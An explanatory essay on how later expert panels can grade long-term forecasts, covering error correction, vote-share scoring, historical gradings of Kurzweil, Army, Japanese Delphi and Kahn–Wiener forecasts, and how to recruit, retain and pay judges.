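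They tested the method on seven sets of human answers with known truths, with mixed results. In one set about art prices, the true false-alarm rate was 61% and the estimate was 57%. For skin lesions, people missed 29% of true cases and raised false alarms on 43% of the others, but the estimates were 13% and 29%. The estimated a − b was therefore 0.58, when the real value was 0.28. Walter and Irwig would expect errors in this direction from judges who share mistakes. The method did better on a forecasting competition with over 1,000 participants and more than 100 geopolitical events, where scores calculated without the outcomes came close to the true Brier scores.

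### When forecaster and panel make the same mistakes

Even if a and b are known exactly, the correction works only if the panel's errors are unrelated to the forecasts among questions with the same true answer. In the earlier example, the events never happen, a = 90% and b = 20%. Anna forecasts 5% on every question. Ben forecasts 80% on the questions the panel will get wrong and 5% on the rest.

| | Anna | Ben |
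| --- | --- | --- |
| Score against the truth | 0.0025 | 0.1300 |
| Score against the verdict | 0.1825 | 0.0100 |
| Corrected score | 0.0025 | −0.2129 |

Ben is the much worse forecaster, but he gets the better score against the verdict because he is wrong whenever the panel is. The correction increases his lead from 0.17 to 0.22. No real Brier score can be negative, so an average of −0.21 over many questions would alert the organisers to a problem. But if Ben's forecasts on other questions were less accurate, his average could stay positive and look normal.

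Such overlap is likely when forecaster and judges have learned from the same sources. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured it for 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. The researchers then used one model as the judge, marking the others against its answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Kim and colleagues advise measuring the error rates separately for each pair of judge and model. For a panel, that would require a separate a and b for every forecaster, and many more control questions.

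The judges' errors can also depend on the forecasts even when nobody shares a source. "Rapid progress" is a cut-off on a continuous scale, and judges will make most of their mistakes close to it. A good forecaster will tend to answer near 50% on those questions and be confident on the clear ones. If the organisers apply an average false-alarm rate of 20% to clear cases that the panel always gets right, a 5% forecast scores −0.25 each time instead of 0.0025, which makes confident forecasts look better than they are.

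Record temperatures are cut-offs on a continuous scale too, so the weather researchers estimated separate error rates for ten bands of forecast probability. With these separate rates, the AI models beat IFS whichever dataset the researchers treated as the truth. But the new score is no longer proper, because a forecaster can sometimes gain by moving a reported probability into a band with a more favourable correction. This is a minor problem for weather forecasts already on file, but it would be a serious one if a developer trained an AI forecaster on the score. The researchers also regard the corrected score as unreliable when a − b is below 0.05.

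### Scoring against the majority or the vote share

So far the verdict has been a single "yes" or "no". The organisers could instead score the forecast r against s, the share of judges who vote "yes", using (r − s)². Scoring the forecast against each judge separately and averaging the results gives (r − s)² + s(1 − s). Both methods rank forecasts the same way because the forecaster can't affect s(1 − s).

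A majority vote can remove a lot of individual error. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 98% of the time, but only 80% if they all make the same mistakes. Real panels fall in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

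Scoring against the majority verdict ignores the margin, so a 5–4 vote counts the same as a 9–0 vote, and one judge can decide the score. Suppose a forecaster gave "yes" a 95% probability. If the panel votes 5–4 for "yes", the score against the majority is 0.0025, but if one judge switches sides, it is 0.9025. When the forecast is scored against the vote share instead, the same switch changes the score only from 0.16 to 0.26.

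Scoring against the vote share preserves the panel's margin but counts dissent as if the event had partly happened. If an event did happen and seven of nine judges say so, a forecaster who gave it 100% has a squared error of 0.049, while one who gave it 78% has an error of almost zero. The second forecaster ranks higher for matching the judges' split, even though the first forecast was closer to what happened.

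Rescaling can fix this on average. If each judge has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the share of judges voting yes, s, averages 80% when the event happened and 20% when it didn't. The formula (s − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) turns these averages into 1 and 0, and a 7–2 vote becomes 0.96. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a related method that scores people against the average of everyone's forecasts after pushing that average towards 0 or 1.

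The rescaled share needs only the judges' average error rates, whereas calculating the majority's error rates from those of individual judges also requires knowing how far the judges' mistakes overlap. If the judges share mistakes with one another, the rescaled share becomes noisier but remains correct on average. Neither method helps if the judges share their mistakes with the forecaster. Organisers can calculate both scores later if they keep each judge's vote, but they cannot recover the share from the majority verdict alone.

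## What happened when later judges graded old forecasts

People who grade old forecasts usually have to extract them from a book or report and decide what would count as being right, because the forecasts were rarely written as clear yes-or-no questions. This work is the closest thing so far to a test of a later panel, although Open Philanthropy found only a few systematic studies, all with serious limitations. The share of forecasts judged correct ranges from 10% to 89%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the graders' rules.

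### Kurzweil's count and the volunteers' count

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers from two internet forums to rate them on a five-point scale, from "true" through "cannot decide" to "false". Nine volunteers gave 531 ratings. One rated all 172 statements, and another rated only ten.

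The first group of judges called 42% of Kurzweil's statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated nearly all the same statements on the same scale and was harsher, calling 30% true and 57% false. Only one volunteer rated most of the statements in this second round, and the volunteers could choose which ones to rate. Kurzweil had also graded himself, counting 102 of 108 predictions correct on one list (94%) and 127 of 147 on another (86%).

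Readers of the results suggested several reasons for the gap. Kurzweil knows what he meant by a vague sentence and will read it charitably, while a stranger may not. Volunteers may also not have heard of the latest technology, or Kurzweil may believe that gadgets are more widespread than they are. One reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's case for each verdict to see how often they changed their minds. That would have separated ignorance of the facts from disagreement about words, but Armstrong's exercise didn't include it.

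Another reason, suggested by the totals of 108, 147 and 172, is that people divide the same kind of text into different numbers of predictions. Suppose a book contains four unrelated predictions that come true, stated in one sentence each, and one failed idea spelled out in four sentences. Someone who counts ideas will find 80% correct (4 of 5), and someone who counts sentences will find 50% (4 of 8).

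Splitting a prediction into parts can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, and complained that the second was trivial. But the instructions, which *Assessing Kurzweil* prints in full, told judges not to penalise triviality, so the failed prediction counted as one hit and one miss.

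Other instructions were stricter. Judges were told not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone who believed a statement in 1999 could have profited from it. Armstrong was generous about timing and let predictions for 2009 count if they had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil seemed to have forced many predictions into a round ten years.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. The 34 volunteers returned 3,078 ratings, of which 52% were "false" and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The judges disagreed a fair amount, with an average standard deviation of 0.97 points per statement. They were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality, which they rated "false".

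The drop from 42% to about 24% may partly reflect forecasting twenty years ahead instead of ten, but the judges were also different people and the later predictions had no grace period. Shifting the judging date by a few months could also change the results. The volunteers were working in the spring of 2020, and Armstrong told them to ignore the current situation and rate the world of 2019. One reader noticed that the pandemic had since made two of Kurzweil's false predictions true: that most meetings and most teaching would happen remotely.

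### When half true counts as true

Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, got much higher scores from professional judges in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took descriptions of future warfare from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer, and reworded them as 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), producing 637 ratings. Because the paper dates from 2018, they were judging about two years early and may have missed a few developments that arrived by 2020.

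A technology counted as available if any developed country had a prototype that had passed its tests, or if it was on sale or in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require wide adoption, because armies often wait for a war before buying new weapons in quantity. They found readiness much easier to judge than impact or adoption.

Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing rating rather than the average, and gave extra weight to clear published evidence and to the experts they considered most knowledgeable. For the statement that armies would use robotic ground vehicles as scouts, seven judges gave 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0.3. Most cases were probably as easy as that one. But the final ratings depended partly on Kott and Perconti's own judgment, and they report no measure of agreement among the judges.

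The average rating was 0.76. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) also counted the statements rated at least half true, which came to 66 of 81, or 81%. Seven of those were rated exactly half true. Counting only statements rated more than half true gives 59, or 73%, based on the figures in their significance test. They also reviewed the list themselves and judged that at least 72 statements, or 89%, named an area where research had advanced and was still going on. By this measure, a forecast can count as correct even if the technology doesn't exist. They summarize their result as "76% or better", depending on the definition of accurate, but this leaves out the 73%.

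How partial success is counted matters even more in Japan, which has the longest record of official forecasts graded later. Since 1971 the government has surveyed experts about every five years on what science and technology will achieve over the next thirty years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questionnaire at least twice and see a summary of the group's answers in between. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how twelve expert panels graded the first five surveys as part of the ninth survey. Each of those five surveys had between 644 and 1,149 topics. The panels could rate a topic as fully realised, partially realised or not realised, and they rated about 70% as fully or partially realised.

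"Partially realised" is a broad category. It includes topics of which only some of the content came true, and topics that came true from some points of view but not from others. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the verdicts that panels reached about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Year of verdict | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
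| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Whether Japanese forecasting got better or worse depends on how much credit partial realisation gets. If only full realisation counts, the first survey was the most accurate and each later one did worse. Including partial realisation makes the first survey the least accurate, at 64%, while the fifth reached 68%.

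The share of topics that were fully realised halved between the third survey and the fifth, possibly because the questions got harder. Topics that the experts expected relatively soon fell from 24% of the first survey to under 2% of the fifth, and Yokoo reports that topics expected early were more likely to come true. The Institute for Future Engineering points out that later surveys also had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depend on social conditions, are hard to judge, and often end up as "partially realised". But such topics fell from 31% of the third survey to 27% of the fifth, so they can't explain the drop between those two.

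A "not realised" verdict can also hide a partial success. The fifth survey included a forecast that an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system that could also carry data, would reach almost every country by 2004. The panels graded this as unrealised because another technology had taken its place. They gave the same reason for around 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. A judge who asked whether people could exchange data across borders might have graded the ISDN forecast as realised.

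### How averaging can overrule the judges

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list. This design is closer than most to the proposed procedure because it used a fixed list, a fixed date and judges who worked independently.

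*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges from industry and universities rated the forecasts. The possible ratings were "Bingo" (1) for a remarkable prediction that had materialised, "Okay" (2) for a good one that had materialised, "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) and "What?" (5). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts such as business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their worst to forecasts such as human hibernation.

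The scale mixes two questions, whether the innovation arrived and how impressive the prediction was, which can produce odd results. If seven judges choose "Okay" and one chooses "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, even though seven of the eight believe it came true. If four choose "Bingo" and four choose "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, even though the panel is evenly split.

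Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranks like these is technically improper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result. He did not have the individual ratings needed to check this. Counting how many judges thought each innovation had arrived would have avoided the problem.

### Right event, wrong year

Some graders required the event to happen at about the right time. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied about 300 forecasts and counted one as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. Kott and Perconti report success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

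Under this rule, an event forecast for ten years ahead has to occur between 7 and 13 years after the forecast, and one forecast for thirty years ahead between 21 and 39 years after. If the event comes too early, the forecast fails. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology that had arrived at any time up to 2020, so a system that entered service in 2001 would have counted. They describe their 76% as "far higher" than the 14%, but the two figures measure different things.

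The choice of rule can also change which forecasters look best. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to come true eventually, while those based on quantitative methods were the most accurate on timing. A panel that decides only *whether* an event has happened would tend to favour expert forecasts, and one that also checks the date would favour quantitative ones.

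The Japanese panels did not compare dates, because it is often hard to say what year a technology was realised. Yokoo gives an example of an error this could hide. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, shortly after the experts had filled in the questionnaire. A panel would be correct to judge the technology "realised", but that verdict would not show that the forecast was 18 years out.

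Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the 30% rule to a new set of forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which picked 17 documents partly for their analytical rigour. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) found that the success rate did not fall with longer time horizons. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. For technology forecasts alone it was 37%, compared with 14% for the long-range technology forecasts in Fye's study.

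Since the rule was the same, the difference probably comes mostly from the documents. Of 28 verified forecasts in a NASA report on space, 19 succeeded. In a 1964 study by the think tank RAND, fewer than a fifth of 61 did. Mullins also reports that only 16% of the 61 forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded, but 60 of them came from that same RAND study, so this is weak evidence about expert opinion in general.

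### Which forecasts reach a verdict

Mullins's team used analysts rather than a standing panel. The analysts looked up whether and when each event had happened, usually in at least two sources, and asked experts when the sources conflicted or were insufficient. They judged 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but verified only 435, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of information. The overall success rate of 35% covers only those 435. Across all 761, the rate would be 20% if every unverified forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts that are hard to verify may well have a different success rate from the rest.

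Even the verified forecasts often needed interpreting. The analysts rated 41% of them as requiring moderate or extensive interpretation, and only 22% as requiring none. Some terms had gone out of use, such as gross national product, and some countries no longer existed, such as Yugoslavia. One forecast in the RAND study was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but they had had the bazooka since 1942, so the analysts concluded that they were probably misreading the forecast.

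Other graders removed the difficult cases at the start. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague, such as a "growing role of information", and those about secret technologies that the judges couldn't assess from public sources. This is reasonable, but their 76% applies only to forecasts that were already fairly easy to judge, and this kind of filter removes the questions that most need a panel.

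Ratings also differed greatly by subject. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. Albright suggests this is because the trends towards cheaper and more capable computers were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar split, with average ratings of 0.87 for sensing, computing and cyber warfare and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

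Forecasts about what a technology will do to society seem harder still. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with later events and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on their way to fulfilment. Technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy.

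Arb Research, a small consultancy, tried to take difficulty into account in 2022. A co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy had asked it to grade the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for reasons other than the accuracy of their predictions. In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions. It found hundreds, nearly all looking thirty or more years ahead, and scored them with help from contractors. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

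Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). This helps distinguish foresight from trivial hits, such as the credit Heinlein got for predicting that there would be no time travel. But a difficulty rating is another judgment made decades later. Arb lowered one of Clarke's predictions to a 3, which removed it from the strictest category, and the client who commissioned the work disagreed.

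Arb offered readers $5 for every cell of its spreadsheet that their corrections changed. Some readers still thought it was very debatable which predictions had come true. The programmer Dan Luu published a separate analysis of futurists' records that included responses to several such gradings. The client called the three writers' overall record "fine" but conceded that there was no quantitative benchmark for this judgment and that others might judge the same predictions differently.

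### Comparing the percentages

| Forecasts | Years ahead | Who decided | What counted as correct | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil on 2009 | 10 | Nine volunteers | "True" or "weakly true" by 2011 | 42% |
| The same | 10 | Youtopia volunteers | The same | 30% |
| Kurzweil on 2019 | 20 | 34 volunteers | "True" or "weakly true" in 2019 | about 24% |
| Asimov's nonfiction | 30 or more | Arb and contractors | Judged correct | about 50% |
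| Kahn and Wiener's list | 33 | Albright's eight experts | Average rating of 2 or lower | about 45% |
| Military technology | 20–30 | Ten Army scientists, adjudicated by Kott and Perconti | At least half true by 2020 | 81% |
| Technology in general | 11 or more | Fye and colleagues | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mixed subjects | 10 or more | Mullins's analysts | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
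| Fifth Japanese survey | up to 30, judged after about 20 | Expert panels | Fully realised | 10% |
| The same | the same | The same | Fully or partially realised | 68% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the forecasters, because the rows differ in too many ways. Comparisons within a study, or between studies that share a method, are more useful. Counting partial successes differently, with the verdicts unchanged, moved the Japanese figure by 58 percentage points. Using different documents under the same timing rule moved the figure for long-range technology forecasts by 23 points. Two groups of volunteers with nearly the same instructions differed by 12 points on Kurzweil.

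Three cases are not enough to conclude that the choice of judges matters less than the choice of rule. Both groups of volunteers came from the internet, and nobody had a panel of historians, for example, grade the same statements. But the rule for partial success made a very large difference in these studies, and organisers can easily set it in advance.

It is also unclear what a poor forecaster would have scored. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's. When a reader asked how to calculate the chance rate, the reply was that this was a subjective impression and that the predictions were too varied and ambiguous for a base rate. Another reader proposed having non-experts mark which of Kurzweil's new predictions they believed, then comparing the results ten years later. This would at least have shown whether the predictions looked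 obvious at the time.

### Forecasts without probabilities

Nearly all of these forecasts were flat statements that something would happen, though some had been hedged in the original. Kott and Perconti turned sentences of the form "it is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available by 2020" into "X will be available by 2020". A forecaster who thought X had a 30% chance therefore got the same grade as one who was certain of it.

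Without probabilities, a forecaster can also score hits by predicting both outcomes. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that cancer, colds and tooth decay would all be conquered. As long as colds remain uncured, that is one hit and one miss. The military list contains a similar pair from different authors. One author predicts an aircraft laser that can destroy another aircraft, and another predicts that no ground or air platform will have laser weapons. If the list had many such pairs, its accuracy would move towards 50% whatever happened. A forecaster who had to give probabilities that add up to 100% could not guarantee a hit this way.

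Kahn and Wiener came closest to stating a probability. They wrote that for each of their hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred to come true. His main evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That covers odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%, so each innovation on the main list should have a probability above 83%.

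On that reading we can work out a rough Brier score. If they gave every item 90% and 45% came true, the average is

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45,

which is far worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% throughout. If by "very likely" they meant only 65%, the score improves to 0.29. The hit rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what a reader decides they meant. Graders could ask several people what probability the wording conveys to them, and have separate judges, who haven't seen the text, find out what happened. The score would still depend partly on the readers.

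Probabilities wouldn't fix what Kott and Perconti consider a more profound limitation. They could not count the technologies that arrived without anyone in their sources predicting them. Any grading that starts from what a forecaster chose to write about has the same limitation. An author who correctly predicted laser-guided tank shells and nothing else would score 100%. With an AI system, researchers can choose the questions and require a probability for each one, including for developments that the system would never have mentioned. They would still miss anything that nobody thought to ask about.

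## Choosing the judges and keeping a panel for decades

The people who graded old forecasts were often whoever was willing, such as the forum volunteers who graded Kurzweil's and the contractors who graded Asimov's. An organiser who wants a verdict in 2045 can plan further ahead, but the relevant field of expertise may not exist yet, and many people who agree to serve today will have lost interest by then.

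### Who counts as an expert

LEAP shows how much work it takes to choose experts, even for a panel that starts at once. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. They divided these people into four groups and built a list of potential invitees (a sampling frame) for each. They found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and economists through publication databases and an existing expert panel. They found industry experts through the author lists of leading AI models and the staff of well-funded companies, and policy experts through the staff pages of think tanks. They also asked invitees to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which helped produce another 172 invitations.

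In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Of the about 4,000 people on the lists, 280 (7%) took part. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. Most of the other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations.

Participants also differed from invitees. In the first wave, 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of invitees. 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. The organisers correct for this by raking, adjusting the weight of each person's answers until the sample resembles the invitees on several traits at once. If lab employment were the only trait, each lab employee would count as 18/8 = 2.25 people and everyone else as 82/92 =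 0.89.

Reweighting made no meaningful difference to LEAP's forecasts, but it could decide a close vote. Suppose 90% of lab employees and 46% of everyone else vote "rapid". The unweighted share is 49.5% and the weighted share is 53.9%, so the majority depends on which share the organisers use, and they should choose before the vote. Raking corrects only for traits the organisers can see. If the lab employees who answer surveys know less about unreleased systems than their colleagues, giving them more weight won't correct for that.

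For a panel in 2045, the organisers would need a rule that someone can apply later, such as "the 200 most cited AI researchers of the previous ten years". Such rules can become outdated. LEAP's search for computer scientists used a database's topic categories, which included machine learning for mineral prospecting. Its industry lists came from a chatbot leaderboard and a database of company funding, and both may be gone in twenty years. Citation counts may also become a poor guide to expertise if AI systems write much of the literature. It would be sensible to record the rule's purpose along with the rule, and to name someone who can adapt it.

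### Who appoints the judges

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Judges in this test exchange text messages with a computer and with people, and the computer passes if they can't reliably pick it out. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules of the bet, which had to provide for judges who would serve up to 27 years later.

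Kapor and Kurzweil each get a seat on a three-person committee, or can name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third to represent a "middle ground" position. The committee then appoints the three judges. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, fills his seat with the person who best represents the views in his 2002 essay. The foundation also chooses the middle member if the two sides can't agree.

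This would be a good model for a dispute between an AI developer and its critics, because neither side could choose the judges alone. But it gives the middle member a lot of power, since the committee also writes the detailed procedure. In each trial, every judge spends two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must match or beat that of at least two of the people. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how to combine their results. A computer with an even chance of passing each trial would have an 88% chance of passing at least one of three and a 13% chance of passing all three.

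One of the eligibility rules is already out of date. It requires the judges to be people whose intelligence "has not been enhanced" by machine intelligence, and it gives the use of an external computer as an example of enhancement. Read literally, the rule could disqualify anyone who works with an AI assistant. Kapor and Kurzweil can change a rule that turns out to be unfair or infeasible, and the committee can do so if either of them is unavailable.

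### Naming judges now or recruiting them later

If the organisers name the judges now, nobody can later pick judges for the verdict they are likely to give. But the judges may leave, and their expertise may go out of date. Recruiting in 2045 avoids both problems, but the recruiters may already know what the candidates think. A lottery among everyone who meets published criteria would make it harder to choose a panel for its likely verdict.

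LEAP has a standing panel. Completed responses from experts fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, then by another 4% between the second and third, though some of the missing experts may have skipped a month and come back. The panel was still running in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a first-wave question for the first time. But the organisers have promised only "at least three years" of surveys, and three years would end before the vote on AI progress in December 2030.

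Suppose the panel of 339 loses 10% of its members each year and nobody replaces them. After 15 years, about 70 would remain (339 × 0.9¹⁵). The 10% rate is fairly optimistic, because a loss of 4% per monthly survey would remove 39% in the first year.

The people who stay are unlikely to be a random sample. Between the second and third surveys, completions fell by 1.7% among economists and 7.2% among policy researchers. But 1.7% is only about one economist, so this is weak evidence of a lasting difference between the groups. The larger risk is that people's willingness to stay depends on their views about AI. Someone who thinks AI is transforming the world will probably find the surveys more interesting than someone who thinks it is overhyped.

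Even a modest difference in dropout rates would change the panel's balance. Suppose a panel is split evenly between people inclined to vote "rapid" and people inclined not to. If the first group loses 7% of its members a year and the second loses 13%, about 78 of the 339 members are left after 15 years, and 73% of them lean towards "rapid", even though nobody has changed their mind. Organisers could check for this by comparing the original forecasts of members who left with those of members who stayed, and could recruit replacements to restore the balance.

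### What a larger panel adds

The usual argument for a large panel is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If judges are each more likely to be right than wrong and err independently, a majority is more reliable than a single judge, and its reliability approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority on a panel of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority on a panel of nine is right 90%.

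The theorem also implies that adding experts makes a panel less reliable when each expert is more likely to be wrong than right. On a question that misleads most experts, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a nine-member panel is right 27% of the time, and the majority of a 101-member panel only about 2%.

Real judges don't err independently, because they read the same papers and talk to one another. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, and let v be the variance of a single judge's vote around the rate expected given the true answer. The variance of the average of n votes is then

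v[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

An average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With r = 0.2, a panel of 100 counts as 100/20.8 = 4.8 independent judges. However many judges the organisers add, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is five. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority 84% of the time, so the panel of 100 should do about that well. (The exact figure depends on how the errors overlap, which a single correlation doesn't fully describe.)

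At the same correlation, LEAP's 339 experts are equivalent to 4.9 independent judges, and the 70 who remain are equivalent to 4.7. Losing 269 people therefore barely reduces the effective panel size, and organisers should worry much more about whether the people who leave have different views from those who stay.

They should also care more about the variety of judges than the number. Twenty judges with a correlation of 0.05 count as about ten independent judges, while a panel with a correlation of 0.2 never counts as more than five, however large it is. Recruiting from different professions may help, but perhaps not by much, since Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the forecasts of their four groups were small and rarely statistically significant.

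### Weighting judges by test questions

Organisers could give more weight to judges who do well on questions with known answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method, the classical model, and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Risk analysts use it to estimate quantities such as the failure rate of a dam.

Each expert gives three numbers for every quantity: a low value with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, a median, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it. Some of the quantities are test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert, about 18 of 20 true values should fall between the low and high values, with about half on each side of the median.

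The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, match this pattern at least as badly. Under the standard approximation, an expert with one true value below the range, one above it and nine inside it on each side of the median scores 1. With two below, two above and eight on each side of the median, the score is 0.62. With five in each of the four regions, it is about 0.00014. The method multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, so a few experts often get nearly all the weight.

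Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). The method beat equal weighting in 32 of them when they used the same test questions to set the weights and to evaluate the result. This comparison favours the method, as Robert Clemen had pointed out in 2008. Clemen set the weights with some questions left out, checked the result on those questions, and found no clear advantage. Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against the method, because it raises the weight of experts who did badly on the question used for the check.

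To answer the criticism, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the test questions and evaluated the result on the rest. The method then scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. Its calibration was worse, but its much narrower ranges outweighed that in the score. This is decent evidence that the method gives more informative estimates, but weaker evidence that it would bring a panel's verdict closer to the truth.

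The method could work fairly directly for nowcasts, such as the share of taxi trips made by self-driving cars. Yes-or-no verdicts need a different weight. If judges err independently and are equally accurate on "yes" and "no" questions, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability c is ln[c/(1 − c)]. This is 2.20 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% judge should outvote five 60% judges. But organisers would struggle to tell them apart, because with 20 test questions, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 10 percentage points for a judge who is right 75% of the time. The test questions, like control questions, would also probably be easier than the ones that need a panel.

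### Judges who made forecasts themselves

LEAP's panelists forecast how the panel will vote, and many of them may later vote on that panel. A panelist who predicted a high share for "rapid" could vote "rapid" to improve their score. One vote moves the share by only 0.3 percentage points on a panel of 339, but by 1.4 points on a panel of 70. Organisers can remove this incentive by excluding each forecaster's own vote when scoring them.

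Forecasters who honestly see the world as they expected it to be are harder to deal with. Kurzweil graded his own predictions far more generously than strangers did, perhaps without meaning to. Judges who made no forecasts on the question would therefore be better, if there are enough of them.

An AI forecaster doesn't need a vote on the panel, but employees of its developer might have one. Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. It seems reasonable to exclude employees of the company whose system is being scored, but excluding everyone in the industry would remove many of the people who know most about what AI can do. Several panelists already skip LEAP questions on which they have inside information. That is sensible when forecasting, but a panel needs such information to decide what has happened.

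### Paying for an honest verdict

LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. At the median time of 44 minutes, that is roughly $227 an hour. Superforecasters get half as much per survey and spend about twice as long on it, so higher pay doesn't seem to be what makes people try hard. A flat fee also pays the same for a careless verdict as for a careful one.

Organisers could pay judges for accuracy if there is some chance of learning the truth. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when only some answers will be checked. Organisers could collect all the verdicts, pick one in ten questions at random, commission a thorough investigation of each, and pay judges by their accuracy on those questions alone. This could work for a question about the number of taxi trips, but not for one about whether progress was "rapid".

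When nothing can be checked, the simplest alternative is to pay judges for agreeing with one another. But a judge who expects to be in the minority then earns more by going along with the majority, as in the picture-labelling game. Judges who know one another could also agree on an answer in advance.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to protect minority views. Each judge gives a verdict and predicts how the others will vote, then receives a bonus if their verdict is more common than the judges predicted. Suppose they typically predict 20% for "yes" and the actual share is 35%. A "yes" vote then scores ln(35/20) = 0.56, while a "no" vote scores ln(65/80) = −0.21. In theory, judges can expect to score best by being honest, because people who hold a view should expect it to be more common than others expect.

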